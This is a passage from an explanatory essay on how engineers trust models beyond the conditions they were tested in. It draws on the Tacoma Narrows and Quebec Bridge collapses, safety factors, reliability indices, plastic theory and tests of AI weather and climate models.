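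The bridge was designed to withstand winds of 120 miles an hour, according to another article in STRUCTURE, so the steady push of the wind was not a problem. But workers noticed the deck moving while they were still building it. After the bridge opened in July 1940, waves ran along the deck even in modest winds, and drivers saw oncoming cars disappear behind the crests. Frederick Farquharson, an engineer at the University of Washington, studied the motion on a 54-foot model. The owners installed hydraulic buffers and tied the side spans down with cables, which snapped in the first windstorm. Farquharson then recommended rounding off the flat sides of the girders, and the owners had already ordered the steel when the bridge fell.

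On the morning of 7 November the wind at the Tacoma Narrows Bridge rose to 42 miles an hour. The pressure of a steady wind increases with the square of its speed, so the pressure on the bridge was about an eighth of what the design allowed for. According to STRUCTURE's *Galloping Gertie, Part 2*, the deck at first rose and fell 38 times a minute. Soon after ten o'clock it suddenly began to twist instead, 12 times a minute, until the roadway was tilting 45 degrees one way and then the other. At 11:02 a 600-foot section of roadway fell into the water, and almost all the rest of the main span followed about six minutes later (Olson, Wolf and Hook, *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse*, 2015). Everyone escaped except a dog in a car.

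The federal government appointed Ammann, the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán and the engineer Glenn Woodruff to investigate. In March 1941 they reported that the bridge was "well designed and built to resist safely all static forces" that designers usually considered, including wind. They found the materials and workmanship good. The bridge had failed because the wind set off oscillations that an extremely flexible structure could not absorb. Engineers had not realised that the forces that wrecked light, short bridges could affect one of this size. The investigators added that the usual criteria for stiffness under static loads don't necessarily apply to moving loads.

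The theory was right about static load, and its success there helped lead to a bridge design in which twisting mattered more. Cable tension could replace deep trusses for handling uneven traffic, but the trusses had also helped the deck resist twisting, and Moisseiff's calculation left out that contribution. The 1950 replacement bridge has trusses 33 feet deep, a wider deck, and gratings in the roadway to let the wind through.

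### Why it twisted

For decades, physics textbooks used the bridge as an example of resonance. A child on a swing goes higher if someone pushes in time with the swing, and in the same way, the textbooks explained, the wind pushed in time with the bridge. Olson and colleagues found this explanation in the *New York Times* two days after the collapse. It reached generations of students through a film loop and a popular textbook of the 1960s. In this account the deck's angle of twist θ follows

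θ″ + bθ′ + ω²θ = F cos(Ωt),

where b is the bridge's damping, ω sets its natural frequency, and the right-hand side is a push from the wind that keeps its own rhythm Ω whatever the bridge does. The twisting is worst when Ω matches ω, and it dies down if the wind blows harder or more gently.

A gale has no regular rhythm of its own, but it can acquire one by shedding eddies from an obstacle. A blunt object typically sheds eddies at a frequency of 0.1 to 0.2 times the wind speed divided by the object's depth. In a wind of 42 miles an hour, a girder 8 feet deep would shed them roughly 0.8 to 1.5 times a second. The bridge was twisting once every five seconds, several times too slowly to match.

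In 1991 the engineers Yusuf Billah and Robert Scanlan rejected the textbook account. As Olson and colleagues summarise it, they related the collapse to an amplification that keeps increasing with wind speed, whereas resonance peaks at one speed and then falls away. Engineers call this kind of motion **torsional flutter**. The deck's own twisting changes the way air flows round it, and the altered flow pushes the deck further in the direction it is already turning. The push is roughly proportional to the speed of twisting, so it belongs with the damping:

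θ″ + (b − a)θ′ + ω²θ = 0,

where a depends on the wind speed. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the solution, an oscillation whose size varies as e^(kt), with k = (a − b)/2. In a light wind a is smaller than b, and any twisting dies away. Above some critical wind speed a is larger than b, the total damping is negative, and every swing is bigger than the last. If a exceeded b by only 0.02 per second, the twisting would double about every 70 seconds, or every 14 swings. Walkers had the same effect on the sideways sway of London's Millennium Bridge.

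*Tacoma Bridge Failure* (2004) also favours negative damping and presents a physical model of the feedback. Some details are still unresolved, including how the large eddies above and below the deck fed energy into it. The 1941 investigators thought a slipping cable band had probably started the twisting. This is compatible with flutter, because negative damping amplifies a disturbance but doesn't have to start it.

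The two explanations lead to different designs. An engineer who believed in resonance might try to keep the bridge's natural frequency away from that of the eddies, and would expect winds above the dangerous speed to be harmless. If the cause is flutter, no speed above the critical one is safe, so she has to make the critical speed higher than that of any wind that will occur at the site.

### Do bridges fail because earlier ones succeeded?

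The Tacoma Narrows collapse seems to be part of a pattern. Paul Sibly, whose 1977 doctoral thesis was on predicting structural failures, and his supervisor A. C. Walker studied 143 structural accidents, according to Engineers Ireland's *The 30 year failure cycle*. They concluded that some of the worst came at the end of a run of successes. Designers start cautiously with a new type of bridge, then make it longer, lighter and cheaper as they grow more confident, until an effect that was negligible in the early bridges causes one to collapse.

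Their first case, the Dee Bridge, fits well. At almost 100 feet, it was the longest cast-iron railway bridge of its type, and it collapsed in 1847. The engineer Henry Petroski recounts in American Scientist (2004) that the government's inspector disliked the type but had approved the bridge because so many like it seemed to be standing. The later cases were the Tay Bridge in 1879, the Quebec Bridge in 1907, Tacoma Narrows in 1940, and two steel box-girder bridges, one in Wales and one in Australia, that collapsed during construction in 1970. These failures came 32, 28, 33 and 30 years apart, and Petroski suggests that major failures happen about once in a professional generation.

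The regular timing of the failures is the least convincing part of Sibly and Walker's argument, because a researcher with 143 accidents to choose from could probably find a handful at almost any regular spacing. Their cases also don't all show the same mistake. None of the Tay Bridge's spans was longer than engineers of the time were used to. Its designer had assumed a wind force barely a fifth of what it might have been, and a later study found signs of metal fatigue in a loosely built structure. The Quebec Bridge's span was a record, but the official inquiry also found that the project was disorganised and that its chief consultant never visited the site.

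The theory's one real prediction also had an ambiguous result. In the early 1990s Petroski speculated that the next major failure would come around 2000, most likely in a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from straight cables fixed to towers. The spans of these bridges kept growing and their cables vibrated, but none had collapsed by 2004. Petroski pointed instead to the swaying footbridges in Paris and London. The American steel construction institute's magazine published the argument that closing the Millennium Bridge could count as a major bridge failure, although nothing fell (AISC, 2006). If the type of bridge and the meaning of "failure" can both change after the event, it is hard to see what would have counted against the cycle. Petroski asked whether the cycle was just a string of coincidences, but he didn't think the lack of a collapse was enough to abandon it.

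Testing the claim properly would require counting the types of bridge that engineers extended beyond tested conditions without disaster, as well as those that fell. Without the count of successes, nobody can tell how much extending a design raises the risk of collapse.

A model's success under one set of conditions may not show that it will work under others. Suppose engineers have built twenty suspension bridges with heavy, deep decks, and all of them stand. They would stand if deflection theory covered everything that matters at any size, but also if it left out a twisting force too weak to move a heavy deck. The record is equally probable on both assumptions, so by Bayes' rule it doesn't favor either. The twenty successes show that the theory works for bridges like those, but engineers can easily mistake them for evidence that it will work for a twenty-first bridge with a deck half as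 deep.

### Established laws and uncertain parts

Yet people do extrapolate successfully. Engineers design bridges longer than any built before, and most of these bridges stand. Oliver and colleagues justify such predictions by appealing to the structure of physical models.

Such a model usually combines a theory that nobody seriously doubts in the relevant conditions, such as the conservation of momentum, with **embedded models** that are less certain. For the footbridge, the balance of forces is the reliable theory. The embedded models include the rule that steel stretches in proportion to the force on it and the rule for how the bearings resist turning. Embedded models need calibration and testing, and the engineer must not use them outside the range in which this was done.

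This restricts her less than it seems to, because an embedded model has its own range, separate from the bridge's. The steel responds only to how far it is stretched and to conditions such as its temperature, whatever the total load on the deck. If laboratory tests on small samples cover strains up to 0.14%, they cover the footbridge at 12 kN/m, even though the bridge has never carried that load. They would also cover a bridge of a completely new shape, as long as its steel stretched no further. So the whole model can be used beyond the conditions in which it was tested while every uncertain part stays within the range of its own tests.

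The uncertain parts will still be somewhat wrong, so the engineer has to account for their errors in the prediction. Oliver and colleagues put the discrepancy inside the embedded model, as the engineers in Worms later did with their bridge's temperature. For the footbridge, engineers could add an error term to the bearing model, estimate it from the measured sag, and include it when calculating the moment.

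Their process has three steps. First, the modeller calibrates the embedded models together with their error terms. Then she checks whether all the data, including the data she used for calibration, are plausible results of the model. If they aren't, the error terms don't account for the model's faults. Finally, in a step they call predictive assessment, she checks whether the prediction depends strongly on anything the data hardly tested, and whether it uses any embedded model outside its range.

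They demonstrate this on a weight attached to a spring and a damper, a device that slows the motion. The model is

m·x″ + c·x′ + k·x = 0,

with a constant damping coefficient c. In the simulated "real" system, the damper's fluid warms up as it works, which changes c. The modeller has nine slightly noisy readings of the position for a mass of 1 and nine for a mass of 2. She wants the maximum speed for a mass of 5, a quantity she hasn't measured at a mass she hasn't tried. Oliver and colleagues consider three modellers who know different things:

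- The first is confident that the equation is right. Her fit looks good, with k at about 2.95 when the true value is 3, but some of the readings she fitted are so improbable under her model that she has to reject it. The errors are small, but she can't explain them, so she has no idea how large they would be for a heavier mass.
- The second suspects the damper but doesn't know what is wrong with it. She can let c vary at random by enough to cover the readings, and that still doesn't justify a prediction for a mass of 5, because she has no reason to think the same variation would be enough.
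- The third has noticed that the damper gets warm. A heavier mass loses its energy more slowly, so the fluid's temperature should vary less, and so should c. If she is right, the variation she found for a mass of 1 will be more than enough for a mass of 5.

The third modeller can test her idea by calibrating on only the readings for a mass of 2. The best-fitting spread in c then falls from 0.041 to 0.023, and her prediction for a mass of 5 gives the true maximum speed a reasonable probability.

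The second and third modellers have the same equation, readings and statistical model of the error. Only the third is justified in extrapolating, because she has a physical explanation that she could check, and the second could not have made up for the lack of one with better statistics.

Oliver and colleagues chose a simple system whose true behaviour they knew, so their example shows how the method works but not how often it would succeed. They also acknowledge that if nobody has recognised a phenomenon, the model has no embedded part to represent it, and the assessment can't reveal that the tests missed it. This limitation is serious because it applies to Tacoma Narrows. An engineer who applied the method to Moisseiff's design in 1938 would have found reliable laws of mechanics, well-tested steel, and strains within the tested range. She would have approved the bridge unless she had also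 listed the forces that moving air exerts on a moving deck.

### Testing the parts before the whole

The other common reason for trusting an untested system is that its makers tested the pieces. Engineers arrange these tests in a **validation pyramid**. The bottom level has many cheap, well-controlled experiments, each involving one embedded model. Higher levels have fewer experiments, because each one combines several models, costs more and is harder to control. The top level has a few tests on something like the complete system, if the budget allows.

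For the footbridge, the bottom layer would be steel samples in a testing machine and a single bearing in a laboratory. The next might be a full-size girder on two bearings, and the top would be the load test on the finished bridge. Data from the bottom layer are best for calibration because no other part of the system can affect the results. Data from the top layer are too few and too noisy for calibration, but they offer the best chance of noticing a phenomenon that the model leaves out.

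The pyramid is weakest where parts interact. Suppose the laboratory turns an unloaded bearing by hand and finds that it moves freely. On the bridge, the same bearing carries half the weight of the span, which presses its surfaces together and makes it harder to turn. The laboratory result was accurate, but only for an unloaded bearing. If the only test on the finished bridge measures something that hardly depends on the bearings, such as the total weight on its supports, the model can pass both tests and still be wrong. Oliver and colleagues warn about this combination. They recommend checking that some test close to the real use is sensitive to each embedded model, though they leave the modeller to judge what is close enough from knowledge of the system.

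There are also far more interactions than parts. A system with ten parts has 45 possible pairs and 120 groups of three, and tests on single parts cover none of them. Most of these combinations don't matter, and engineers rely on physical knowledge to decide which do. At Tacoma the steel, cables and workmanship were all good, and the deck was strong enough. The failure came from the way the deck interacted with a wind that was not especially strong, which no test on either alone would have found. Farquharson's wind-tunnel model tested the two together, but by then the bridge was already open.

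### Weather and climate beyond the record

Physics-based weather models are built in the way Oliver and colleagues describe, from laws of motion and embedded models of things like clouds. Machine-learned models infer the weather's behaviour from a few decades of past data, so going beyond those data is a harder test for them. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones from the training data of a model named FourCastNet, then tested it on 20 storms of Category 5, the strongest category. It forecast ordinary weather as well as before but made these storms far too weak, barely exceeding the strongest tropical storms left in its training data. Removing the same amount of data at random did not have this effect. When the researchers removed the strong storms from only one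 ocean, the model could still predict some of them there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. In a follow-up, *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) gave the same explanation for forecasts of Dubai's 2024 storm. Two learned models predicted over 50 mm of rain in 12 hours, five days ahead. The local maximum in their training data was only 33 mm, but the data included comparable storms from other regions. Weather that breaks a local record can therefore lie well within the range of a model's training data. This may partly explain why other results from 2026 conflict. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found that a physics-based model beat learned ones that give a single forecast. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq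 and colleagues (2026) tested newer learned models that give a range of outcomes. These beat a leading physics-based system on record heat and cold at almost every lead time, partly by raising fewer false alarms. Strong winds remain harder to forecast. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that the best learned models located cyclones more accurately than the physics-based system but tended to underestimate their peak winds.

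Forecasters can check a weather forecast within days, but no one can check a projection of the temperature in 2100 in time to use the result. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that climate projection differs from longer-range weather forecasting because data for many of the relevant conditions don't exist yet, and some of those conditions will never occur. Each projection gives the warming that would follow if emissions took a certain path, but the world will take only one path.

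Climate models also combine established laws with embedded models. Energy and mass will still be conserved in a warmer world. But most clouds are much smaller than the cells into which a climate model divides the atmosphere, so modellers represent them with approximate rules adjusted to fit today's climate. Modellers can test these rules against each day's weather, but only in today's climate. Climate projections depend heavily on the rules, and if clouds respond differently to several degrees of warming than to a warm week, the rules will be outside the range in which they were tested.

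Old climate projections provide a partial test, since some of the years they covered have passed. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, from models published between 1970 and 2007, with the warming that followed. Ten were consistent with it, and 14 were when the researchers allowed for differences between the assumed and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences on temperature.

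To see what this adjustment does, suppose a modeller assumed that these influences would trap an extra 0.6 watts per square metre each decade, and so projected 0.3 °C of warming per decade. The influences actually grew by 0.4 watts per square metre each decade, and the world warmed by 0.2 °C per decade. The projection was 50% too high because the modeller misjudged the future of industry, but the model was right that each extra watt brings half a degree of warming. The adjusted count is therefore the fairer test of the models. The unadjusted count would matter more to someone who had used a projection to plan a sea wall, because errors in the assumed influences and errors in the physics would both affect her plan.

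Climate models have a good record of predicting the planet's average temperature, and modellers made these predictions before the outcome was known. But that record covers a period of fairly modest warming. It doesn't test the models' predictions of local rainfall, and a world three or four degrees warmer may behave differently from the one in which they were tested. Newer models aren't automatically more reliable. Several that modellers prepared for the 2021 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' scientific body on the subject, projected faster warming than other evidence suggested was likely. The panel therefore combined the models' temperature projections with evidence from observed warming instead of simply averaging the projections.

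### When agreement among models is evidence

When a prediction has not been tested against the outcome, people may rely instead on how many models agree. For example, a prediction that a region will become drier can seem much more convincing when it comes from thirty climate models from around the world than from one.

How much better depends on whether the models would make the same mistakes. Suppose each of n models has an error of typical size σ, and the errors of any two have a correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of all the models then has an error with variance

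σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

If the errors are unrelated, averaging thirty models reduces the typical error to 18% of σ. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging reduces the typical error only to 57% of σ, about the same as averaging three models with unrelated errors. Adding a thousand more models would hardly help, because the first term in the brackets doesn't shrink.

Climate models can share errors for several reasons. Modelling centres borrow code from one another, sometimes an entire model of the atmosphere or ocean, so two models with different names can have much of their code in common. Modellers also read the same research and compare their results with the same measurements. Even teams that share no code have similar limits on computing power, so they all have to approximate small clouds. The correlation between the models' errors, ρ, is difficult to estimate for a future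 climate, because that would require knowing the errors.

The spread among the models has the same weakness. If they all leave out the same process, the true value can lie outside their range, and the range will not be wider to reflect the error.

Agreement between models is stronger evidence when they differ in the assumption that is in doubt. If models with quite different rules for clouds all predict drying in a region, the result probably doesn't depend on getting the clouds right. The case is stronger still if someone can explain the drying from established physics and see signs of it in measurements, since that evidence doesn't come from the models. Before the footbridge's load test, ten engineers could have calculated its sag with ten different programs. If they had all assumed that the bearings turned freely, they would all have got about 52 mm for a bridge that sags 40 mm. Only an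 eleventh engineer who gave the bearings some stiffness would have got a different answer and shown that the result depended on the bearings.

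## Acting safely on a model known to be inexact

However carefully an engineer refines the mesh, fits the parameters and tests the predictions, her model will still be somewhat wrong. She may never learn whether the midspan moment on the footbridge is 500 kN m or nearer 400. But if the girder can carry 900 kN m, the bridge will stand either way, and she can approve it. Her approval depends on the fifth premise, that the remaining error is smaller than the safety margin. Much of the trust people place in bridges depends on such margins, and less than they might think on accurate models.

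### Safety factors

A **safety factor** is the load at which a structure would fail in a particular way, divided by the load the designer expects. For the footbridge it is 900/500, or 1.8. Builders have presumably always added some spare strength, but *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) dates the numerical factor to the second half of the nineteenth century. The Oxford English Dictionary's earliest example of the term comes from an 1858 textbook by W. J. M. Rankine. In the 1860s, the German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for tension.

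According to the standard accounts that Hansson summarises, the factor protects against five things:

- loads higher than the designer foresaw
- material worse than she foresaw
- an imperfect theory of how the structure fails
- kinds of failure that nobody knows about
- human error, for instance in the design

Statistics can describe the first two, at least roughly. The other three are errors in the theory or in how someone uses it, and Hansson doubts that anyone can correct a calculation for the possibility that the calculation itself is wrong. A safety factor of 1.8 doesn't need that correction, because it will cover a thin flange, a misjudged bearing or a modest arithmetic error even if nobody knows which occurred.

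Nobody derived the early safety factors from a theory of safety. According to Taras (2021), European steel designers around 1930 divided the stress at which steel breaks by 3, which allowed a stress of about 140 MPa. By about 1950 they were dividing the stress at which it yields (starts to stretch permanently) by about 1.7. For steel that yields at 240 MPa, this gives 141 MPa, almost the same stress as the old rule allowed.

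### Separate factors for separate doubts

A single factor treats every load as equally uncertain, although an engineer knows the weight of a steel girder much better than the weight of the traffic that will cross it over 75 years. Modern codes therefore use **load and resistance factors**, which increase each load by its own amount and may also reduce the strength. AASHTO, the association of American state highway officials, publishes the code for highway bridges in the United States. Nowak and Iatsko (2017), in *Revised load and resistance factors for the AASHTO LRFD Bridge Design Specifications*, give its basic requirement, which in simpler symbols is

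1.25D + 1.50A + 1.75T ≤ φR.

D is the effect of the structure's own weight, A that of the asphalt, T that of traffic, and R the calculated strength. The resistance factor φ is 1.00 for bending in steel girders and 0.90 for bending in reinforced concrete.

A road-bridge girder might carry a moment of 200 kN m from the structure's weight, 40 from the asphalt and 260 from traffic. The total is 500 kN m, and the code requires a strength of 250 + 60 + 455 = 765 kN m. A second girder with the same total, but with 360 from the structure's weight and 100 from traffic, needs only 685 kN m because more of its load is predictable.

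These factors are in part more scientific than a plain 1.8, but they also depend on judgment and assumptions. *Updating the Calibration Report for AASHTO LRFD Code* (Kulicki, Prucz and colleagues, 2007) reconstructs how they were derived. In the 1980s there were no reliable measurements of American trucks, so the code's developers used a mid-1970s Ontario survey of 9,250 trucks, which had weighed only trucks that looked heavily loaded. They treated these as two weeks of heavy traffic, left out the two heaviest as outliers, and extrapolated to the 18 million trucks that would cross in 75 years. Kulicki and colleagues acknowledge that extrapolating this far is subjective. The developers also had to assume that maintenance would preserve every bridge's original strength and that trucks would not get heavier.

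Engineers filled some of the gaps with experience. ASPIRE (2008), a magazine about concrete bridges, describes the older American safety factors as subjective choices that had proved safe, though nobody knew how safe. When code writers introduced separate load factors in the 1960s, they chose them by comparison with bridges designed under the old rules. Later calibrations used probability, but code writers commonly choose even the target probability by calculating it for existing designs that have served well.

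This is a sensible way to use a long record of standing bridges, as long as engineers remember that the record supports the old model and the old factor together. Suppose the footbridges in the record were all designed with a factor of 1.8 and a model that assumed the bearings turned freely. A designer with a more accurate model finds that stiff bearings lower the moment to 403 kN m, applies the same factor, and orders a girder that can carry 725 kN m instead of 900. She has removed the extra margin that the old model's error provided, so if the bearings later break free, the factor falls to 1.45.

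Alvi worries that safety factors can make engineers overconfident, but would reduce a factor only when engineers have clearly reduced the uncertainty it covers, and would raise it for unusual structures.

### The reliability index

To compare margins, engineers need a measure that takes account of uncertainty as well as average strength. Let R be the capacity of a girder and Q the demand on it, both uncertain, with means μ and standard deviations σ. The girder fails if Q exceeds R. The **reliability index** β is the average margin divided by the standard deviation of the margin:

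β = (μ_R − μ_Q)/√(σ_R² + σ_Q²).

This simple form applies if R and Q are independent and normally distributed. The probability of failure is then Φ(−β), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

For the footbridge, let the capacity be 900 ± 90 kN m and the demand 500 ± 75 kN m. Then

β = (900 − 500)/√(90² + 75²) = 400/117 = 3.4,

and the probability of failure is about 3 in 10,000. Now suppose the model has understated the average demand, and the true figure is 650. The index falls to 250/117, or 2.1, and the probability rises to about 1.6 in 100. The girder is still 38% stronger than it needs to be on average, yet it has become about fifty times more likely to fail.

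Failure probabilities also depend on the extreme ends of the distributions, where there are hardly any data. If the engineer knew the capacity was exactly 900 kN m and the demand followed a normal distribution, the chance of failure would be about 5 in 100 million. With a lognormal distribution of the same mean and standard deviation, it would be 3 in 100,000, about 600 times higher. She could hardly tell from ordinary measurements which distribution to use, because the two curves almost coincide in the middle. The chance that the demand exceeds 575 kN m is 15.9% under the normal distribution and 15.6% under the lognormal. Hansson cites this problem as a major reason designers often use safety factors even where they would prefer to use probabilities.

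AASHTO (2010) gives a target reliability index of 3.5 for its main strength requirement. This corresponds to a 2 in 10,000 chance that load exceeds strength during a bridge's 75-year design life. Kulicki and colleagues report indices from about 3.5 to 4.0 for girders designed to the code.

### What the probability leaves out

The calculation behind this target is mainly about single components, which is one reason not to conclude that 20 out of every 100,000 bridges will fall down within 75 years. JCSS's *Reliability*, part of an international model code for probabilistic design, recommends separately assessing what happens to the whole structure after one component fails. Neighbouring girders may take over the load, or they may fail too.

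Vrouwenvelder (2014) explains in *Reliability based structural design* that engineers usually lack the data to measure the probability as a frequency, so they treat it as a degree of belief and revise it as they learn more. They can only include hazards they have thought of. He distinguishes hazards that designers foresee and deal with, hazards that are known in principle but that someone overlooks or ignores, and hazards that nobody could foresee.

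The American calibration only partly accounts for human error. For the weight of factory-made girders, it used a scatter of 8% instead of the 4% the Ontario authorities had supplied, and according to Kulicki and colleagues the larger figure allows for human error among other things. A few per cent of extra scatter can cover a careless measurement, but it is too small to cover a designer leaving out the weight of the deck.

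In an invented example, if one design in 500 contains a gross error and half of those bridges fail, gross errors add 10 failures per 10,000 bridges to the 3 that the footbridge calculation gives. About three-quarters of all failures would then come from a cause the calculation ignores. A heavier girder that reduced the calculated figure from 3 to 1 would reduce the real total only from 13 to 11, unless it also prevented some of the failures caused by gross errors. The engineers Thorburn and MacArthur similarly argue that too much emphasis on partial safety factors disguises the real risk, which is gross error in design or construction.

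Hansson imagines a builder who presents a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. According to a risk analysis, lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars for each life they could be expected to save. Hansson thinks a good engineer should put them in anyway, because the analysis may be wrong. This seems right, although it can't be a rule for every precaution, since any calculation may be wrong and no owner can pay for protection against everything. The case for lifeboats is strong because they work whatever makes the ship sink.

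A calculated probability of failure is still useful for comparing designs. If two girders are vulnerable to the same kinds of blunder, the one with a reliability index of 3.4 is a better choice than the one with 2.1, even if neither number predicts how often such girders fail.

### Being wrong about the forces and right about the strength

Sometimes an engineer can do better than add a margin, by showing that her error does not affect whether the structure collapses. Jacques Heyman, a British engineer who helped develop the plastic theory of structures, illustrates this with a four-legged table. Designing the legs seems to require knowing the force in each. Equilibrium gives only three equations for the four forces, so engineers add assumptions about how the table and the floor deform, and a computer solves for the forces. But a real café table rocks. If one leg is a fraction of a millimetre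 off the ground, it carries nothing, whatever the computer calculated, and a slight push changes which leg it is. In *The Structural Engineer's View of Ancient Buildings*, Heyman (2018) concludes that such a structure has no single "actual" state to calculate. The forces depend on small construction errors and ground movements that nobody can know in advance.

According to the **safe theorem** of plasticity, also known as the lower-bound theorem, a structure will not collapse under a load if an engineer can find any pattern of internal forces that balances the load and nowhere exceeds the structure's strength. The pattern need not be the real one, so the engineer can show that the structure is safe without knowing the actual forces inside it. In his memoir *Skeletons*, Heyman shortens the theorem to "If a structure can stand, then it will".

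A beam with clamped ends shows why it works. Let it have the footbridge's span and load, and let it be able to carry a moment of 250 kN m anywhere along its length. Elastic theory, which assumes that the steel always springs back, gives 333 kN m at the ends and 167 at midspan, so the beam looks too weak. Equilibrium requires only that the moment at the ends and the moment at midspan add up to 500. A pattern with 250 at each of these places meets that requirement, so the beam can carry the load. As the load grows, this happens:

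1. At 7.5 kN/m the moment at the ends reaches 250, and the steel there yields.
2. The ends keep resisting with 250 kN m while they bend further, and midspan takes the additional moment.
3. At 10 kN/m midspan reaches 250 as well. Only a heavier load would make the beam collapse.

The second step requires **ductility**, the ability to stretch a long way without losing strength. A glass or cast-iron beam lacks it, so its ends would snap at 7.5 kN/m. Midspan would suddenly have to carry 375 kN m, and the beam would break at three-quarters of the load the theorem seemed to guarantee. Heyman excludes both materials. The theorem also requires that no part buckles, since a slender column that bows sideways loses much of its strength just when the parts around it depend on it to keep carrying load. The textbook *Structural and Stress Analysis* adds that the movements must stay too small to change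 how the load acts on the structure.

If the footbridge meets these conditions, the engineers don't need to determine whether its midspan moment is 500 or 403 kN m. The moments calculated for free bearings, 500 kN m at midspan and zero at the ends, balance the load and stay well below 900 kN m. The girder is therefore safe from collapse however stiff the bearings are, provided that they still support the bridge after the rust gives way. The engineers can't use the theorem to predict how far the bridge will sag, whether it will sway, or how quickly cracks will grow, because those depend on the actual forces.

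Heyman used the theorem on cathedrals, where it is even more useful because centuries of settlement have cracked the masonry in ways no survey can fully record. Stone isn't ductile like steel, so he adapted the theorem by assuming that masonry can't resist being pulled apart and that its stones neither crush nor slide. An arch is then safe if a line representing the path of the compressive force fits inside the stonework. A semicircular arch needs a thickness of just over 10% of its radius for this, so a thickness of 20% gives a "geometrical" safety factor of about 2. An engineer can also calculate the smallest and largest thrust that a flying buttress, which props up a high vault from outside, can take. These limits are enough for her to design temporary props when masons have to rebuild the buttress, even though she doesn't know the true thrust.

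The theorem also helps explain why structures designed with inaccurate models so often stand. Heyman thinks engineering courses mislead students by presenting elastic calculations as descriptions of real structures, but he would reassure them that the calculations produce a state in which the structure can stand. An engineer can be wrong about the supports and still get forces that balance the load. The theorem didn't protect the Sleipner designers, because their calculated shear balanced only about half of the water pressure.

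Many engineers get a similar benefit by calculating the extremes. Hare (2021), in *Our Use of Engineering Models*, describes a building whose foundations may be rigid, free to rotate, or anything in between. A designer can analyse both extremes and make each part strong enough for the worse one, instead of trying to model the soil exactly. Hare also suggests letting some parts fail harmlessly. If a concrete slab joining two towers might crack in an earthquake, it can be better to choose where it will crack, and check that the towers would be safe without it, than to make it strong enough to hold them together.

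### Proof loading

An owner who doubts the calculations for a bridge can run a **proof load test**, which puts a heavy load on the bridge to see whether it holds. Survival is direct evidence of strength, even if no one understands why the bridge is strong. A diagnostic load test, like the one on the footbridge, instead measures the structure's response in order to improve a model.

How much a load test shows depends on the load. Suppose the footbridge's capacity is 900 ± 90 kN m, as before, and a crew adds weight until the moment reaches 500 kN m. The engineer was already almost certain the bridge could carry this, so its survival hardly changes the probability of failure. If the crew goes on to 700 kN m and the bridge holds, she can rule out every capacity below 700 kN m, and the probability of failure drops from about 3.2 to 0.6 in 10,000. But the bridge had a 1.3% chance of breaking during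 the test, about forty times the chance that it would ever have failed in use.

She also learns nothing new about demand from the test. If the average demand is really 650 kN m, passing the same test reduces the probability of failure only from 1.6 to 1.1 in 100. *Structural reliability updating through proof load testing* (De Vries, 2026) develops a Bayesian method for combining such results with what engineers know about reinforced concrete road bridges. If engineers also use sensors to check for signs of damage during the test, they may be able to show the same reliability with a smaller load.

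A passed test also becomes less informative with time. Fatigue cracks grow under millions of ordinary loads, but a test applies one large load once, so a girder with a growing crack can pass and break years later. Corrosion may also remove steel after the test. Vrouwenvelder describes a similar effect with inspections, using the example of a fatigue crack measured in the tenth year. The reliability index rises at first because the engineers are less uncertain, but later falls below the original forecast because the crack was somewhat worse than they had hoped. He calls the proof load the ultimate test, but recommends careful thought about the uncertainties that remain.

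A proof test with parked lorries shows whether a bridge can carry their weight, but not how it will respond to wind. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge would presumably have passed such a test, yet it collapsed in the wind in 1940.

### The Quebec Bridge

The designers of the Quebec Bridge used up their margin in several ways at once. The bridge was to carry trains over the St Lawrence River on two steel arms, each reaching out from a pier and held down at the shore end by an anchor arm. In 1900 the consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, had the main span lengthened from 1,600 to 1,800 feet, which would make it the longest in the world. If the weight per foot stays the same, the bending moment from a bridge's own weight grows with the square of the span, so this change alone would add about 27%. A longer span also needs heavier steel, which increases the moment further.

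Peter Szlapka, the designer at the Phoenix Bridge Company, calculated the forces in the bridge from an assumed weight that was too low. Cooper accepted that weight, and nobody recalculated it in time. When the error was discovered, much of the steel was already in place, and Cooper decided to continue. Engineers Ireland's *The Quebec Bridge collapse* calls this decision extraordinary because he had also allowed very high working stresses. Allowing higher stresses under ordinary loads reduces the safety factor, so the bridge had less margin for an error in its weight.

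The third weakness was in the lower chords, the long members along the bottom of each arm, which the weight of the bridge compressed lengthwise. Each chord consisted of tall steel plates side by side, with a light lattice riveted across them to make them act as one column. If the lattice gives way, the plates can bend separately and buckle at a much lower load. For their size, the Quebec chords had less lattice, less rivet area and less sideways stiffness than the chords of earlier great cantilever bridges.

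Three such faults together could exhaust a margin that would have covered any one of them. A safety factor of 1.8, as on the footbridge, falls to 1.5 if the allowed stress is raised by a fifth, and to 1.25 if the load is also a fifth greater than assumed. If the member is then a quarter weaker than the theory predicts, the factor is 0.94 and the member fails. The sizes of these faults are illustrative, not the ones at Quebec.

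There were warnings. According to ENR, a construction magazine, workers had dropped and bent one of the chords, A9L, in the storage yard in 1905, and the engineers considered the repair satisfactory. In June 1907 Norman McLure, Cooper's man on the site, reported that A9L and other members were out of line, but neither he nor Cooper was alarmed. The Royal Commission on Collapse of Quebec Bridge (1908) published a letter from that August proposing to pull some bent plates back into line with 15 to 20 bolts. More chords bent during the month, and some workers were worried enough to stay at home.

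A foreman stopped work on 27 August, and McLure went to New York the next day to see Cooper, but the foreman changed his mind and work resumed. At 12:16 p.m. on 29 August Cooper telegraphed the company's office in Phoenixville, Pennsylvania, to add no more load to the bridge. STRUCTURE magazine's *Quebec Bridge, The First Failure, 1907* records that the telegram arrived an hour later, and that the bridge fell at about 5:30, when McLure was just reaching Phoenixville. Chord A9L buckled first and its partner A9R immediately after, according to *Collapse of the Quebec Bridge, 1907*. Seventy-five workers died, and 11 of those on the span survived.

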